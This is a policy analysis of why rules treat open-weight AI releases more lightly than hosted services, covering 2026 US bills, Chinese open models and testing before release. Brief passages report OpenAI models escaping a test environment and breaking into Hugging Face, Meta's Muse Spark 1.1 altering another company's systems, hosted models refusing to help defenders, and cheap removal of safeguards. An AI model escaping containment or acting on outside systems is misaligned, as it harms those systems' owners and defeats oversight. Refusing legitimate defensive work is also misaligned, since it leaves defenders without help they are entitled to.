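Other proposals treat a shortage of American open models as the problem. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones. Those warnings would need evidence about Chinese models, but mostly about dangers to their users, such as hijacking or insecure code, rather than about what an attacker could do to others with the same weights. Promoting a model's adoption also doesn't test whether its developer should have published it.

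The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that the benefits, including lower AI costs, reach companies across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). This argument is a reason to use a larger benefit of open release, B, in the earlier calculation. Doubling B from 10 to 20 would raise the acceptable chance of a missed danger from about 0.4% to 0.8%. A lawmaker persuaded by the argument would still need test results to know whether a model was within that limit.

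AI labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including foreign theft and distillation of their models. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer support this protection if the labs that claim it commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

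Gupta, Fuller and Speer want American open models released on a regular schedule because developers now struggle to plan around one-off releases, and many choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead. A known schedule would also let evaluators book several weeks with the weights before each release, whereas AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline.

Labs that wanted the antitrust protection would have to pass the evaluation before releasing a model openly, but not necessarily before launching a hosted one. Other developers could still publish models without it. The evaluation's value would depend on what counted as a pass and on whether evaluators could fine-tune the model first.

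The bargain could also give labs a reason to want their models to fail the evaluation. The leading labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. If its models kept failing, a lab that wanted the legal protection but not the competition could have the protection without releasing anything. Congress could reduce that incentive by ending the protection after a missed release, but this would put pressure on evaluators to pass a model that might be dangerous. Letting the lab release an older, safer model instead would avoid both problems, as long as that model was still good enough for people to use.

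## Why rules often bind hosted services more tightly

Several rules require less evidence for open-weight releases than for hosted services, even though nobody can recall open weights, which seems a good reason to require more. China's Interim Measures cover public services but not downloads, the EU AI Act exempts open models below its systemic-risk threshold from some documentation duties, and the White House's August framework reportedly leaves out open models. There are seven main explanations for this pattern, and a public fight over Chinese open models in the summer of 2026 tested most of them.

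### A host can carry out orders

A regulator that finds a fault in a hosted model can tell one company to fix it. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but nobody could have switched off thousands of downloaded copies. Defenders of open models accept this. Nvidia's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

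Rules that continue to apply after launch need someone who runs the model and can see or stop what it does. Examples are China's requirement to suspend users who break the rules, the incident reports in the state laws, and the shutdown powers proposed in Congress. The best counterargument is that downloaded models often have such an operator too. When a company offers someone else's open model as a service, authorities can act against that company, as the Hangzhou court did in the Ultraman case.

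Before release, an open-weight developer is as easy to find as a host and still has the only copies of the model. The lack of anyone to instruct after release therefore doesn't explain differences in duties before launch, and it is no reason to exclude open models from the August framework, which reviews models before release.

### Users can remove the safeguards

A test of a model's safeguards shows little if users can remove them the next day. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests this as one probable reason for the August exclusion, because removable safeguards would make a government safety review "pretty toothless". A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from the newest open model by Z.AI (formerly Zhipu).

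In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, does not say whether the answer would have worked.

MacCarthy replies that closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is weak because a host decides whether to offer fine-tuning, and distillation copies abilities into a different model while the host's filters stay in place.

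A better reply is that evaluators can remove the model's refusals themselves and then measure what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Executive Order 14409 calls for a benchmark of cyber capabilities, which would give a useful result even for a model with no safeguards, so the objection does not apply to that kind of test.

Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which helps explain why so much official advice, such as NIST's first draft on misuse, consists of measures that only a host could carry out. The same fact can also lead to a stricter rule, as it does under the EU's code of practice.

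### Other countries will go on publishing models

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios there was "a huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones. An American review of open models might therefore miss the most important ones while delaying their American competitors. David Sacks, quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), said a new agency would create long queues for testing and "handicap the U.S. relative to China". But Sacks was objecting to an agency for frontier AI in general, so his argument also supports looser rules for American hosts.

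MacCarthy wants a mandatory review and a ban on models that fail it. People usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. Some people would still find a banned model, but most businesses would avoid it, as they avoid other illegal goods online. MacCarthy accepts that the law would not reach servers and users abroad, and proposes cooperating with China to address them. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more leverage in negotiating that cooperation if every model had to meet American safety rules before entering its market.

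How well this would work depends partly on the size of the model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery. Holding them in memory takes at least 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people would need a cloud provider. But Z.AI also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the same number of bytes per parameter, its weights would take up about 180 gigabytes and fit on three of those chips, which a small criminal group could own.

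Someone with a one-gigabit connection could also download all of Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours, probably before officials had drafted an order to the platform. MacCarthy's ban would therefore greatly reduce ordinary use but have much less effect on determined misuse. Dario Amodei made a similar point against restrictions on American companies, writing for Anthropic that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

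The limits of national law help explain why the August framework relies on cooperation and why officials have looked to other tools for Chinese models. Even so, the EU applies its AI Act to any developer that places a model on its market, wherever the developer is based.

### Open models bring benefits that hosted ones do not

The signatories of the industry letter argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. Customers can keep their data in-house and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Price also matters. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese open models.

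The signatories also say that defenders need access to the same abilities as attackers. An incident that same week supported this argument. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack. The leading American hosted models had refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

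National rivalry is another reason. According to Tech Brew, the White House probably excluded open models mainly to encourage American companies to build more of them. The article quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI.

These benefits raise B, the value of a release in the earlier calculation. A higher B justifies accepting more risk, but a developer still has to estimate that risk. The benefits also differ by field. Amodei doubts that wide access will always favour defenders, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence about computer security but not about biology.

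Testing also shortens the time people can use a model. A 30-day review takes up about 4% of that time if people would use the model for two years, and about 17% if a better one replaces it after six months. This is a good reason to keep tests quick, and to skip them for models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that an exemption for open models could also give Chinese developers a boost. Unpredictable treatment of American hosts could have the same effect. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in August that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if they came to see American ones as unreliable. The senators proposed a review process set out in law.

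The benefits of openness explain more of the pattern than any other factor. The EU cited research and economic growth when it created its exemption, and both NTIA's 2024 report and the 2025 AI Action Plan gave similar reasons for leaving developers free to publish.

### Publication has legal protection

American export rules exclude information that is already public, and weights may count as speech under the First Amendment. Sharma (2026), who teaches law at Fordham University, writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a true ban on downloads "may not even be lawful". Sharma thinks this is why every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchases.

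Courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before speech, so a licence requirement for publishing weights would be harder to defend than a duty to test a model and send the results to an agency. Even that duty could be challenged, because the First Amendment also limits what the government can force people to disclose. The exclusion for published information is less of an obstacle before release, since the weights are not yet public.

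Legal protection explains why the diffusion rule of January 2025 exempted open weights. It may also explain why Executive Order 14409 specifically disclaims any licence for "publication". It can't explain the rules in China or the EU, where the First Amendment does not apply, and it is a poor explanation for the August framework, because an invitation to submit a model for voluntary review would not stop anyone from publishing it.

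### Compliance costs hurt small developers most

Some testing costs are about the same for a large company and a university group. If a thorough set of tests costs $2 million, that is 0.2% of the budget of a lab that spends $1 billion on AI, but 20% of the budget of a group that spends $10 million. The smaller group might give up the project or stop sharing its weights. Many academic developers also have no service that could earn the money back.

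How a developer releases its models is a poor guide to its size. Large companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia publish weights, while many start-ups sell only a hosted service. A rule can protect small developers more precisely by exempting weaker models or companies with low revenue. Amodei would exempt less capable models from mandatory tests, including those from start-ups and academia.

The EU grants relief from documentation duties based on a model's openness as well as its capability, while the revenue thresholds in the three state laws help both small hosts and small open-weight labs.

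### The strongest models have mostly been hosted

Rules aimed at the most capable models will apply to hosted services first if the leading labs keep their best weights private. On this account, nobody decided to regulate open models more lightly. The models that officials restricted in June 2026 were all hosted and were among the most capable at the time.

This account is becoming less convincing as open models improve. In July, AISI found that their gap in cybersecurity had narrowed since 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The finding came from a competitor and covers one kind of task, but a fixed threshold based on Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits would by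 then have covered an open model.

Weak capability also can't explain why the August framework reportedly excludes open models as a category. If all open models were too weak to matter, a capability threshold would already have excluded them.

### The dispute over Chinese open models in summer 2026

American officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models for some time. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025:

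- add several Chinese labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List
- issue a security advisory that would discourage American companies from using their models
- let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- use the department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open-source models

Officials who worried about holding back innovation stopped all four.

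In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). An interagency panel then approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

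Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the idea. The model performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower price. On 22 July, Kratsios said Moonshot had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. A Moonshot executive had already denied such accusations, and ComplexDiscovery notes that several researchers doubted there was enough time between the two models for copying on that scale.

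The White House was not attacking open release in general. In the same statements, Kratsios defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation, according to Axios (2026). A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The official may be right about a blanket ban, but Bessent had publicly threatened narrower measures.

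Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, urged the president to adopt targeted safeguards instead of cutting off access. One founder, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and benefit Anthropic.

The larger industry letter followed on 24 July with 25 signatories. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and that every model developer in the group already published weights. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models. OpenAI and Google, which had more to lose from cheap competition, soon signed it too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports that the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon.

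Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. It sells only hosted access to its models, so it stood to gain from restrictions on open competitors. But in a reply on 27 July, Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that protectionist bans would not address its main security concerns. He called instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests.

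The two sides disagreed less about testing than the argument suggested. The letter supports "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and red-teaming. It objects to prohibition and premature restrictions, but contains no request to exempt open models from government tests. Amodei thought tests should determine whether open models were more dangerous. Within two weeks, officials told companies that their new review would not cover open models.

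MacCarthy believes that the campaign "overshot its mark" and helped to bring this about. The timing fits that explanation, although the White House has not given its reasons. Meta's plans show how odd the result could be. In testing, its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet by mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing Muse Spark 1.2 less thoroughly just because people will be able to download it.

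### What officials did about Chinese models

The measures that followed were mostly based on a model's origin rather than its capabilities. A defence law passed in December 2025 had already required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, according to Sharma. Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, proposed in a letter to Lutnick on 29 July banning more Chinese models and extending the ban to all federal contractors.

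Congress took up similar ideas in the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes a House bill to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would cover models from ten named Chinese companies and versions that others had fine-tuned or distilled from them. By mid-October, neither bill was law, and the US government had not added any Chinese lab to the Entity List over distillation.

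A listing might not have stopped downloads anyway. Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but ComplexDiscovery says it mainly limits what companies can send to the listed firm. Z.AI's case supports the second view. The company was already on the list, yet the government's testers at CAISI could download GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department tightened chip controls in November, restricting sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not require anyone to show what a finished model can do.

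Governments have good reason to worry about hidden flaws in the software they use, and bans on buying a model address that worry. But the bans don't stop a criminal from downloading the same model, and they wouldn't cover an American open model even if it were just as useful for attacking hospitals.

### Reasons for a lighter standard and problems of enforcement

Some of the seven explanations are reasons to accept less evidence for open models. The public may reasonably ask for less if a release brings large benefits, comes from a small academic group or involves a weak model. Other explanations are about how hard it is to enforce a rule once people have the weights. Difficulty of enforcement doesn't make open models safer or more valuable, so it doesn't justify a lower standard by itself.

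| Explanation | What it supports | Does it still apply before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls all the copies | Enforcement is hard | No, because the developer has the only copies |
| Users can remove safeguards | Enforcement is hard | No, because testers can remove them first |
| Foreign labs will keep publishing | Enforcement is hard | Yes, for labs that national law cannot reach |
| Open models bring wide benefits | A lighter standard | Yes, but a short test uses up little of the benefit |
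| Publication has legal protection | Both | Partly, because a licence may still be unconstitutional |
| Costs hurt small developers | A lighter standard for small developers | Yes |
| The strongest models are hosted | A lighter standard for weaker models | Yes, until an open model reaches the threshold |

People often confuse rules on models that are already public with rules on releasing new ones. Chan, in a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, called banning China's open-source models "ultimately impossible." Even if that is right, it applies to models people can already download. It does not show that a developer in California should publish a new model without first checking whether it can help someone break into a bank.

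### The last moment to act

If a rule is hard to enforce after release, that is a reason to apply it earlier. Before release, officials know who has the weights. The developer can also still act on a bad test result, but it loses most of its options once the weights are online.

Testing late therefore adds much more harm under open release than under hosted release. In the earlier example, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and would cause 100 units of harm a month if it were. If nobody would notice the danger for two years without a test, a test before release that catches half of all dangerous models would prevent 60 units of expected harm under either open or hosted release.

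Now suppose the test finishes 22 days after release, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did, based on the release date CAISI gives of 16 June 2026. For a hosted model, the late test still prevents about 58 units, because the developer can withdraw the service when it sees the result. The delay reduces the test's value by only about 3%. For an open-weight model, the late test prevents almost nothing if people keep using the copies they have.

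These figures don't count how a late result helps defenders decide what to fix first. They also hold only if someone acts on a bad result. Under a voluntary review, the developer could still publish a model that did badly. A mandatory test would have more effect if the government could also delay the release, but that is the power an American court would be most likely to strike down.

Z.AI showed in August that a lab can make time for such tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. The capability tests were probably more useful than the extra safeguards, because users can easily remove safeguards once they have the weights.

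The company chose the delay and its length, and no American or European rule required either. Foreign labs are the one enforcement problem that testing before release does not solve. MacCarthy and Amodei look to agreements with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, which threaten both countries. China's draft export list could let officials in Beijing ask for safety tests before a lab publishes its weights. Until they do, outside testers will usually see a Chinese open model early only if its developer hosts it first or invites them to test it.
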